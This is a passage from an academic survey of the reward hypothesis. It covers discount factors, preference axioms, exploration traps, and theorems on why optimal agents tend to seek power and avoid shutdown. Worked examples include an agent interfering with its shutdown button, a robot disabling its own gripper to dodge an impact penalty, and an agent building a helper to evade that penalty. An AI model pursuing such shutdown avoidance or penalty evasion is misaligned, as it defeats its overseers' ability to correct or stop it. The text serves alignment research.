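Bowling and colleagues let every step have its own discount factor, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has just one. Pitis used an example about choosing where to stay to show that this difference matters. An agent walks for ever along the side of a cliff, on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Walking for ever has a utility of 100 on the low path, 0 on the middle path and 50 on the high path. Pitis also assigned utilities to four ways of going down, and asked whether an MDP with one state for each path could reproduce all of these utilities.

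| Route | Utility | Value in the MDP fitted with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle path, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle path, jump one step later | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, go down to the low path at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, start going down one step later | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

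The first five rows determine the rewards. A step on the middle path followed by a jump is worth 70, and jumping at once is worth 80, so the reward for a step on the middle path is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Similarly, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. An agent that stays on the middle path forever therefore gets −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and one that stays on the high path gets −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. The middle path is worth 10 more than the high path in the MDP, although the agent prefers the high path by 50.

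Choosing another discount factor does not help. For any γ below 1, the fitted values are

Middle path for ever: (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ)

High path for ever: (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ)

The difference between them is (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ), which is always 10. The middle path gets its correct value of 0 only if γ is 0.875, and the high path gets its correct value of 50 only if γ is 0.5.

Pitis's solution is to use both of these numbers and let the discount factor depend on the state and action. One set of rewards and discount factors that reproduces every utility in the table is:

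| Step | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from the middle path to the low path | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from the high path to the middle path | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

Staying on the high path is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. Waiting there for one, two or three steps before going down is worth 60, 55 or 52.5, so each step of delay halves the advantage of going down over staying for ever.

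A defender of fixed discounting could reply that the steps may differ in length. A constant discount rate per hour produces all three factors if a step on the high path takes about 6.6 times as long as a step on the low path, and a step on the middle path about 1.3 times as long. Pitis acknowledges that the factors depend on how finely the modeller divides time. The cliff example is therefore a good argument against a fixed discount factor per step, but a weaker one against a fixed rate per hour.

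Differences in duration cannot explain discount factors above 1, however, and Pitis's axioms permit these too. Suppose that half the time an agent trying to stay on the high path slips down to the middle one, where it then jumps at once, and that the discount factor for trying to stay is 1.2. The value U of trying to stay for as long as possible satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80)

which gives U = 182.5. Staying on the high path for ever would bring an infinite total, but the chance of never slipping is zero. Earlier theorists had ruled out such discount factors by requiring every conceivable sequence of steps to have a bounded utility. Pitis answers that an agent does not need to evaluate impossible sequences, just as a chess player does not need an opinion about opening with the same pawn move over and over again.

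A modeller can also keep a fixed discount factor of 0.9 if the reward may depend on the history. The modeller multiplies all later rewards by 0.5/0.9 for each step the agent has spent on the high path, and by 0.875/0.9 for each step on the middle path. Starting to go down after one step on the high path is then worth 25 + 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) × 70 = 60, which is the correct value. So a fixed discount factor with a Markov reward cannot reproduce the agent's preferences, but the reduction succeeds if the modeller drops either restriction.

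### Getting only the best behaviour right

The fitted MDP is wrong about two paths, but it is right about what the agent should do. Its optimal policy is to go down as fast as possible, which is also what the agent prefers, and it gives the correct values for doing so from each path. Pitis proves that this is always possible. For any preferences that meet his axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any discount factor γ below 1, exactly one reward gives every state and action the right optimal value:

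R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ E[ U*(s′) ]

Here U*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U*(s′) is the utility of acting optimally from the next state. Pitis calls the resulting model the optimizing MDP. If a modeller only wants to reproduce the best behaviour in a known environment, all such agents can be modelled as reward maximisers.

The model's reward is adequate while the best behaviour is possible, but can fail once it isn't. Suppose somebody fences off the low path, and the agent on the high path must now either stay there or jump to the middle path, permanently in both cases. With the discount factors from Pitis's table, staying is worth 50 and jumping is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2. In the optimizing MDP, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20. An agent that uses the MDP therefore jumps, which makes it worse off by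 52.

Pitis derives a general formula for the error. If an agent stays for ever on a path with discount factor Γ, and the model uses γ, the formula simplifies to

U = V + (V* − V) × (γ − Γ)/(1 − Γ)

where V is the modelled value of staying and V* is the modelled value of the best policy. For the high path the correction is 100 × 0.4/0.5 = 80, and for the middle path it is 100 × 0.025/0.125 = 20. The correction is proportional to how far staying falls short of the best policy, so it disappears for an agent that acts optimally. Agents that have not yet learned the best policy can also be misled. Pitis thinks this could be serious, because preferences about general goals may be so complicated that no intelligent agent ever finds its best policy.

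A preference between walking forever on one path and walking forever on another may seem artificial, because an agent on a cliff does not choose where it starts. Pitis concedes that an agent only ever chooses between futures that start in the same place, and asks the reader to imagine a designer who chooses the starting point. The fenced cliff example does not need this designer, because the agent makes a real choice from the high path.

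### Rewards fitted in one environment

A reward can also correctly rank everything an agent might do inside an environment and still lead the agent to choose wrongly about whether to stay there. Suppose an agent works forever in a workshop with no exit, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Its best policy earns 1 per step and is worth 10, while a lazier policy earns 0.5 per step and is worth 5. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the best policy worth −10 and the lazier one −15, so the agent behaves as before. In general, adding a constant c to every reward in an endless task adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy and changes none of the agent's choices.

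If someone then opens an exit worth 0, the constant determines whether the agent stays. With the original rewards it stays, because 10 is more than 0, but with the reduced rewards it leaves. An observer who had watched the agent work for years before the exit opened could not have told which reward was correct.

This is consistent with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, in which the reward is unique except for its scale, because their agents also have preferences between histories of different lengths, including the empty history. A preference between taking one more step and stopping determines which steps have positive rewards, and an agent in a workshop without a door never reveals such a preference.

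Abel and Ho compare goals with language. They treat a reward as the form in which an agent expresses a goal, and the ranking of policies it produces as the goal's meaning. Two different rewards can then mean the same thing, as an active and a passive sentence can. The two rewards for the workshop rank policies the same way while the door is closed and differently once it is open. Whether a modeller may replace one reward with another therefore depends on which policies the agent might one day have to compare.

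They illustrate a change that preserves meaning with a runner who wants to complete a marathon in under four hours and sets herself the further goal of beating her previous day's time. If she rewards improvements without penalising setbacks, she earns the most reward by alternating between slower and faster days. To avoid this, the extra rewards must be differences in some function φ of the state, so that they cancel when she returns to her starting state. With discounting, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γφ(s′) − φ(s), which lowers the value of each state s by φ(s) and leaves the best policy unchanged.

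These extra rewards can still distort a comparison between environments. Suppose two environments are each worth 10, and φ is 0 at the entrance to one and 3 at the entrance to the other. With the extra rewards, they appear to be worth 10 and 7. The distortion disappears if the modeller also applies the extra rewards to the step of entering, because the agent then gains γ × 3 on its way into the second environment. A modeller who fits the two environments separately and compares their entrance values omits this step.

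Observers who fit a reward separately in a city and in a village do not know how the two scales compare or where the zero of one lies on the other. Choices between lotteries can supply both. On a scale where the best city life is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, the best village life is worth 7 if the agent is indifferent between it and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the best city life and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The worst village life is worth 2 if the agent is indifferent between it and the same lottery with the chance of the best city life cut to 20 per cent. These two answers are enough to convert every other village value to the city scale, but they require the agent to compare the two environments, and observers cannot get them just by watching it live in each.

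Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if preferences satisfy their additivity axiom, an agent's ranking of the journeys that start from one state determines its ranking of all the journeys it could make from any state it can reach from there. An observer who questions the agent before it chooses between Wide and Narrow can therefore in principle learn its rewards in both, but after the agent makes a one-way move into Narrow, the same method can reveal only its rewards in Narrow.

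Pitis suggests that the agent first choose a goal and then use an MDP specialised for that goal, rather than a single large MDP, because people may find it easier to state accurate preferences between goals than between detailed courses of action. If the same approach were applied to environments, the agent would rank them directly and use a separate reward inside each one. This works well if the agent enters one environment permanently. If it can move back and forth, the best action in one environment may depend on what is available in the others, as in a bandit superprocess.

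### Arguments about the axioms

Whether these results support the reward hypothesis depends on how reasonable the axioms are. Critics have disputed nearly all of them, including transitivity, which Quinn's self-torturer violates.

#### Completeness

An agent that faces two environments will end up in one of them, so a designer who refuses to rank them leaves the choice to chance or to whoever programs the details. But not ranking two options is different from being indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two careers, a small rise in the salary of one should make the agent prefer it, and for many people it would not. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed values such as justice and mercy that may not be comparable, and in 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom.

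Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the completeness axiom fails for living things. Evolution produces organisms that survive in different niches, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than a grasshopper. They conclude that no reward can represent an organism's ultimate goal, which is to persist, because there are many incomparable ways of persisting.

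This seems to confuse an organism's preferences with a ranking of organisms. A grasshopper never has to choose between living as a grasshopper and living as grass. There may be no overall ranking of the organisms that evolution produces, but each organism could still have a complete ranking of the situations it might face. The argument would be stronger for an agent that can choose what kind of agent to become, as people partly do when they enter an environment that will change their values.

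#### Independence

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. If the coin landed heads, the agent gets C whatever it chooses. If the coin landed tails, the agent gets whichever of A and B it chooses. Its choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so it should choose the one it prefers.

Hamidi and Deacon reply that organisms often have limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its expected risk of death at or below 1 per cent a day. Foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2 per cent risk, and sheltering brings 2 units and no risk. Foraging exceeds the limit, so the animal prefers sheltering. But tossing a coin to choose between them brings 6 units on average with an expected risk of exactly 1 per cent, so the animal prefers the coin toss to sheltering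 for certain, which violates independence.

A reward cannot reproduce this preference. If each percentage point of risk subtracts 4 units, foraging is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the same as sheltering and the coin toss. The animal should always forage if risk subtracts less, and always shelter if it subtracts more. An agent that maximises expected reward never strictly prefers a coin toss between two options to both options. Problems with limits of this kind are called constrained MDPs, and Bowling and colleagues agree that these problems can violate both independence and continuity.

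However, the example does not show that such preferences are reasonable. If the coin favours foraging, the animal faces a 2 per cent risk, which exceeds its limit, so by its own standard it should shelter. It can benefit from the coin toss only if something makes it follow the result. Its limit also applies to an expected risk, whereas the lethal limits that Hamidi and Deacon emphasise apply to actual quantities such as body temperature. A modeller can record these quantities in the state and make death a state with no further rewards. Hamidi and Deacon themselves accept that having several needs does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the needs and the state can record which is most urgent.

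#### Temporal γ-indifference

The main argument for the fifth axiom is that an agent should be able to choose between futures without considering its past. This also makes planning much easier, because the Bellman equation depends on it. An agent that wants variety has a good reason to consider its past, but the axiom usually holds again if the state includes the relevant part of that past.

Bowling and colleagues treat risk aversion in the same way. In their example, an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the number it did not get the first time, so its total is always 1. Because its choice depends on the first reward, they propose adding that reward to the state.

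That allows a reward to reproduce the agent's best policy, but no addition to the state can repair preferences that violate independence. Suppose the agent values a lottery at the mean total minus four times the variance. It prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1. Mixing each option with an even chance of 1 turns the first into an even chance of 2 or 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The first now has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth only 0.5 and the agent prefers the certain 1, a reversal that independence rules out.

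#### Continuity

Some people regard certain outcomes as so bad that no benefit could justify even a tiny chance of them. Their preferences violate the continuity axiom, because they rank any lottery with some chance of disaster below any safe outcome. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that agents who satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms still maximise expected utility, but each outcome may have a list of utilities instead of a single one. The agent ranks these lists lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, comparing the first entries and using later ones only to break ties.

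Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's result to agents that act over time. If preferences are also memoryless, each step has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. When there is one infinitely bad outcome and continuity holds for everything else, the list needs only two entries. The agent first maximises its probability of avoiding that outcome and then, among equally safe policies, its expected reward. In one example, an agent gives up a large reward to move in the safer direction, but from another square, where both directions are equally dangerous, it goes for the larger reward.

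A lexicographic order can also represent the agent that compares menus by their best option and counts options only to break ties, which no single number could do. Lexicographic agents are also easier to plan for than agents with a limit on expected risk. As long as the entries that act as discount factors are below 1, a finite problem has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs guarantee neither determinism nor optimality from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to lexicographic agents violating only the continuity axiom.

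Hardly anyone lives by such a ranking. People cross roads every day for a better sandwich, even though this slightly increases their risk of death. In most real environments, no two policies are exactly equally safe, so an agent that put safety strictly first would almost never consider anything else. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic rewards are appropriate only if the objectives cannot be traded off. They also note that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

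Such a reward may not work in other environments, though. Suppose an agent can enter a risky environment worth 100, with a one in a thousand chance of disaster, or a safe one worth 1. A penalty of 100,000 for disaster subtracts 100 from the risky environment's expected value, so the agent chooses the safe one. If the risk falls to one in a million, the same penalty subtracts only 0.1 and the agent chooses the risky one. For any finite set of environments, some penalty is large enough to make the agent choose safety, but no finite penalty is large enough for all possible environments.

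Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to abandon reward altogether. They argue that a value function combines success, failure and delay in one number, which an agent has to recompute whenever the reward or its model of the world changes. Their agent calculates the probability κ(s) of reaching a goal from state s without violating any constraint:

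κ(s) = max over a of [ f₁(s, a) + f₂(s, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) κ(s′) ]

Here f₁ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal at this step without violating a constraint, and f₂ is the probability that it neither achieves the goal nor violates a constraint, and so can continue. If several actions give the same κ, the agent takes the fastest on average. It also records when and where it is likely to succeed or fail, and can reuse these records for other tasks. They may well be a better basis for planning than a single value. But the equation for κ has the same form as Pitis's version of the Bellman equation, with f₁ as the reward and f₂ as a discount factor that depends on the state and action. The rule for breaking ties makes the agent's preferences lexicographic.

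## Artificial agents that keep, lose or change their options, 2002 to 2026

The axioms behind the reward hypothesis concern agents that know the possible outcomes of their actions and the probability of each. Many artificial agents have to learn these by acting. One-way moves are particularly dangerous for such agents, because an agent may make one before learning what it does.

### Two doors in an unknown environment

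In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) studied an agent that knows only that its environment is on a certain list. He called a policy self-optimising if, as the agent's lifetime grows, its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment on the list.

A Bayesian agent gives each environment ν a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1, and follows the policy with the highest weighted average value. A policy's shortfall in an environment is the best possible average reward minus the average reward it achieves, and a policy is self-optimising if its shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment. Hutter proved that the Bayesian policy is self-optimising whenever any policy is. The Bayesian policy minimises the weighted sum of the shortfalls. If another policy's shortfalls all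 shrink to zero, so does their weighted sum, and the Bayesian policy's sum is no larger. The Bayesian policy's shortfall in the true environment μ is at most its weighted sum divided by w(μ), so it shrinks to zero too.

For some lists, however, no policy is self-optimising. Suppose an agent must go through a left door or a right door, which will then lock behind it. Behind one door it will receive a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other it will receive nothing. The list contains two environments, which differ only in which door is the good one, and the agent does not know which environment it is in. If it goes left, its average reward is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, where going right would have earned it 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected average is ½ in both. No policy can average 1 in both environments, because the agent learns which door is good only after one has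 locked behind it.

If the doors did not lock, the agent could try both and stay behind the better one. Hutter showed that self-optimising policies exist for MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent with a lifetime of m steps can act at random for roughly m^(2/3) steps, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best policy under those estimates. With a million steps, it explores for about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total.

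This result does not hold with a fixed discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the next ten steps always carry 65 per cent of the remaining weight, so the reward lost by exploring never becomes negligible. Hutter instead considered weights such as 1/k² for the reward at step k. At step 1,000, the next ten steps carry only about 1 per cent of the remaining weight. These weights depend on the date of a reward, not on its distance from the present, so by Strotz's argument they never make an agent change its plan.

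A modeller can put the choice of door inside a larger MDP by adding the agent's beliefs to the state. If the agent thinks the left door is good with probability 0.7, going left is worth 0.7 per step on average and going right is worth 0.3. The agent would give up as much as 0.3 per step to learn which door is good before choosing. Without that information, going left is the optimal choice in the larger MDP, but the agent still has a 0.3 chance of being wrong forever.

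### Axioms for choosing between environments

The Bayesian agent starts with probabilities. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) takes rewards as given and derives those probabilities from choices. This reverses the approach of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who took probabilities as given and derived utilities.

Their agent considers contracts, each of which fixes a reward for every possible event. It satisfies four conditions:

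- It finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- It accepts a contract exactly when it would reject the contract with all gains and losses reversed.
- If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts any positive multiples of them added together.
- It accepts a contract that cannot lose and does not accept one that is certain to lose.

Sunehag and Hutter proved that such an agent behaves as if it assigned a probability to each event. It accepts contracts with positive expected value and rejects those with negative expected value.

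They then let the agent choose between environments, each with its own events and its own contract. For example, an agent can live on the coast or in the hills, and its reward in each place depends on the weather there. By their definition, it prefers the coast with contract x to the hills with contract y if it would accept x − y as a single contract on the weather in both places. It follows that there are probabilities p for events on the coast and q for events in the hills such that the agent prefers the coast when

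Σ pᵢxᵢ > Σ qⱼyⱼ

If the agent is indifferent between a coast that gives a reward of 10 when it is sunny and nothing otherwise, and hills that always give 6, it must assign a probability of 0.6 to sun on the coast.

This definition assumes most of what the reduction needs to establish. If the coast and the hills both yield 5 whatever the weather, the difference between the contracts is always zero, so the agent must be indifferent. It can prefer Wide to Narrow for the sake of having a choice only if the contract already includes a reward for having one. Abraham would also fail the first condition, which requires the agent to have an opinion about every contract.

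Sunehag and Hutter treat an agent facing a series of choices between environments as choosing one complete policy at the start, as with policies in the toxin puzzle. Contracts may depend on everything that has happened, so the rewards need not be Markov.

They also define an agent's skill from time k onwards as the reward it will obtain divided by the most it could still obtain. This measure does not penalise an agent for options it lost before time k. If the worse room gave a small reward instead of none, an agent trapped there that collected as much reward as it could would have the maximum skill of 1, because it could no longer reach a better room. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter later studied similar forward-looking standards. They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to become optimal by such a standard in every computable environment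 will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. To meet the guarantee, the agent has to keep exploring, and eventually it tries something from which it cannot recover.

### Why most rewards favour the side with more options

An agent that knows its environment can avoid traps, but whether a place is a trap depends on the agent's goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* what optimal agents usually do when we do not know their reward. They were responding to a dispute about whether advanced AI systems would resist being switched off.

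In the simplest case, going left leads to one final state, L, and going right leads to a choice between two, R₁ and R₂. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for its final state, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. If the right side had 99 final states, the probability would be 99/100.

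The theorem does not depend on independent draws. If a reward function makes left optimal, swapping the rewards of L and R₁ makes right optimal. Different functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour right as favour left. For example, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways, of which four put the 10 on the right and two put it on the left.

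The full theorem applies this argument to whole environments. If the right side contains a copy of everything on the left that could be worth doing, plus something more, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as going left. If going left means being shut down, staying on is optimal for most rewards in such an environment. But the result depends on the agent's patience. Suppose going right leads first to a junction, where the agent then chooses between R₁ and R₂. An agent that cares only about its next state compares only the rewards of L and the junction, so each direction is optimal for half the rearrangements.

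Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the optimal value under R, and the average runs over reward functions. The fraction in front scales the result to a reward per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. If the agent can instead go to either of two states and stay there, the starting state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. This figure is unrelated to the probability of 2/3 above. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the general result that a state with more options in the copying sense has at least as much power for most distributions of rewards, whatever the discount factor.

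This average of best values has the same form as Kreps's sum over possible tastes, but here it is the observer who is uncertain about the reward. Each agent knows its own reward and maximises it in an ordinary MDP. If L has the highest reward for an agent, it goes left and loses nothing by giving up R₁ and R₂. The theorem is therefore consistent with the reduction, and it gives no agent a reason to prefer Wide to Narrow when both offer what that agent wants.

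The count depends on which states can have different rewards. If R₁ and R₂ must always have the same reward, the tendency disappears. If the agent can leave a lamp on or off in L, and rewards can depend on the lamp, L becomes two states and the sides are equal. Pattanaik and Xu's measure of freedom had the same difficulty.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They imagine the video-game character Pac-Man, who can go left and die or go right and get a cherry or an apple. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a list of utilities, and chooses an outcome. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can always change its choice from death to a fruit. If every setting that leads to death has n rearrangements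 that lead to a fruit, and all these rearrangements are different, then at least n times as many settings lead to a fruit as to death.

An agent that maximises utility meets this condition with n = 2. So does an agent that picks the outcome with the lowest utility, because the lowest number is also on a fruit in four of the six arrangements. A procedure that chooses death under every setting does not meet the condition. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they compare the action "down" with a set of four alternatives. A procedure that takes the action with the highest immediate reward chooses one of the four alternatives under at least four times as many settings as it chooses "down".

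This makes the theorem more general, but it also shows that the theorem depends mainly on counting. An agent that picks its worst outcome is hardly seeking power in the ordinary sense. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget and will therefore produce stronger tendencies. They also caution that a trained system's goals need not match its training reward. Reward changes a network during training, but the finished system may not try to obtain reward in new situations.

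### Which goals are likely

Suppose designers train an agent to go left, succeed nine times in ten, and otherwise produce an agent with random rewards. The overall probability that the agent goes right is 0.1 × 2/3, or just under 7 per cent. The theorem still holds, since most rearrangements of this distribution favour going right, but designers don't choose an agent's goals by shuffling rewards, so they have no reason to expect those rearrangements.

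The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined what would follow if an agent's desires were random. He found biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He found no bias towards the other means supposedly useful for any goal, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

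Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would help an agent achieve many goals, it does not follow that many agents will pursue power. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Predictions of catastrophe require the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

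The first part of this objection does not apply directly inside an MDP, because the reward already includes everything the agent cares about. If going right is optimal, it is optimal after all the trade-offs. But the objection still applies to the distribution of rewards. If most of the likely rewards give a lot of weight to the people whom an agent would harm by going right, counting all possible rewards gives a poor forecast. The theorem also does not measure how much harm going right would do.

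Thorstad argues that dramatically misaligned goals are less likely than the usual examples suggest. He points out that the agents in those examples are very simple, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This shows that a model need not interpret an instruction as crudely as in the usual examples, but its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do.

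The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes an intermediate position. He thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true but may not predict much, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The closest thing to a reply is a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that training rules out some goals and that the agent acquires one of the rest at random. They prove that, under further simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers the complaint that the original theorem ignored training, but a critic can still dispute the random choice, since training methods may heavily favour some of the remaining goals.

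### Maximising the range of future paths

Turner and colleagues' agents keep options open because of what they can get from them. In 2022 Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed agents that try to occupy as wide a range of future actions and states as possible, with no other goal. They measure this range by entropy, which is highest when an agent spreads its choices evenly over many possibilities. If we count only the variety of actions, the optimal value satisfies

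V(s) = ln Σ over a of exp( γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

In Wide, the agent chooses between two actions before the process ends, so V = ln 2, or about 0.69. In Narrow it has only one action, so V = ln 1 = 0. Before entering either, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its exponential term. With γ = 0.9, it enters Wide with probability 2^0.9/(2^0.9 + 1), or about 65 per cent. With γ = 1, the probability is 2/3, because the agent takes each of the three possible paths with equal probability.

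This agent therefore values Wide over Narrow even if it has no use for y. In early simulations, such agents looked for food and escaped from predators without being rewarded for it, because a dead agent has only one available action. But like the rule that counts options, the objective credits useless actions as much as useful ones. The full version can also reward unpredictable changes of state, which an agent may find in a noisy environment that it does not control.

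No ordinary reward for states and actions can reproduce this behaviour exactly, because a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, and here randomising is strictly better. The modeller can still treat the choice between Wide and Narrow as an MDP by redefining an action as a choice of probabilities, such as "x with probability one half and y with probability one half". The entropy of those probabilities is then an ordinary reward for that action. This MDP has infinitely many actions, and its reward depends on how the agent chooses as well as on what it gets.

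### Penalties that make an agent limit itself

Other designers have tried to stop agents from gaining or losing too many options. Turner discussed one such design, attainable utility preservation, along with his theorem in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He had developed it with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. The agent has its main reward R and also some auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. It pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. With one auxiliary goal, the modified reward is

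R(s, a) − λ | Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing) |

where Q is the value that the agent could obtain on the auxiliary goal after the action, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Burning down a workshop would lower Q and collecting every key in the building would raise it, so the agent has a reason to avoid both.

The agent can also avoid the penalty by giving up abilities. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to a robot, but the route requires it to pick up a master key that would raise Q from 5 to 9. With λ = 2, the penalty is 8 and the delivery is worth 2. If the robot can pick up the key and disable its own gripper in a single step, losing 1 unit of reward, Q stays at 5 and the delivery is worth 9. The robot therefore gives up some reward to restrict its later options, even though its tastes will not change and no rival is watching. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong described a more worrying version,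 in which an agent builds a helper that shares its main goal, then limits its own abilities so that Q barely changes, although the two together can do much more than before.

A penalty of this form still defines an ordinary MDP, because Q depends only on the current state and action once the auxiliary goals and the dynamics are fixed. If the designer instead compares the agent's abilities with those it would have had after doing nothing since the start, the state must also record that baseline. The rule that extra options never hurt does not apply, because adding an option can raise Q and so change the reward for existing actions. Temptation has the same effect in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, but here the designer adds the penalty deliberately.

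### Neutrality about how long one continues

An agent cannot undo its own shutdown, but it may be able to prevent it. Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (the number of steps before shutdown). Such an agent prefers nine coins to eight if it will run for a long time either way, but has no preference between a long run and a short one. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proved that this property and some further conditions lead to a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its acts change the probabilities of different lengths.

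Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will shut an agent down early. The agent will collect 3 coins if that happens and 9 if it doesn't. It can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 10%, but it will then collect 1 coin fewer in either case.

| | Value to an ordinary maximiser | Value to a neutral agent with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6 | ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6 |
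| Interfere with the button | 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 | ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5 |

The ordinary maximiser interferes with the button. The neutral agent leaves it alone, because it keeps the weights at one half whatever it does and so counts only the coin it would lose by interfering.

No reward for histories can represent these preferences. The neutral agent does not care how we divide the probability between a short run with 3 coins and a long run with 9, so the two histories would need the same reward. For the same reason, the short run would need the same reward as a long run with 8 coins. The two long runs would then have equal rewards, but the agent prefers 9 coins to 8. Abraham's values led to the same contradiction.

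However, the neutral agent behaves like a reward maximiser in a different MDP, where its actions cannot change the chance of an early shutdown. A modeller can therefore calculate the agent's choices with the usual methods by planning with that MDP's probabilities, which are wrong for the real environment and which the agent does not have to believe.

In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose trajectory lengths at random. They reduced the reward for a length each time the agent chose it again within a series of runs. In a simplified version with two runs, the agent receives 1 per run, but only 0.9 in the second if it repeats the length, and it cannot remember the first run. An agent that always chooses the same length receives 1.9 in total, and one that tosses a coin each time averages 1.95. An agent that could remember would alternate and receive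 2. The training problem is therefore an MDP whose state records earlier choices, and randomising is optimal only because the agent cannot see that part of the state. These experiments are limited evidence about more capable agents, because an agent that chooses two lengths equally often in a grid world might still give something up to avoid shutdown. The 2025 argument addresses that step in theory.

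### Actions that change the dynamics

An agent that interferes with a shutdown button changes what its later actions can do. *Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025; listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) studies such "model-changing actions" directly. In its example, a robot whose goal is to cross a fast river can try to swim better, or it can place stepping stones, which changes the probability that any given movement gets it across.

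Their model has two levels. In the lower-level MDP, the robot moves about the river with fixed transition probabilities P. In the upper-level MDP, P itself is the state. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses a model-changing action b, and the river then has new probabilities P′ with probability Q(P′ | P, b). The upper-level reward is

R(P, b) = Σ Q(P′ | P, b) J(P′) − C(P, b)

where J(P′) is the average value of acting optimally in the new river, taken over the robot's possible starting positions, and C is the cost of making the change.

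Suppose an episode is worth 4 in the bare river and 10 with stones. Placing stones costs 3 and works half the time, and stones that survive the current stay for good. In the first episode, trying to place them yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 − 3 = 4 on average, the same as doing nothing. But later episodes benefit too. With an upper-level discount factor of 0.9, a river with stones is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The value W of trying until the stones hold satisfies

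W = ½(10 + 0.9 × 100) + ½(4 + 0.9W) − 3

which gives W ≈ 89, compared with 40 for never trying.

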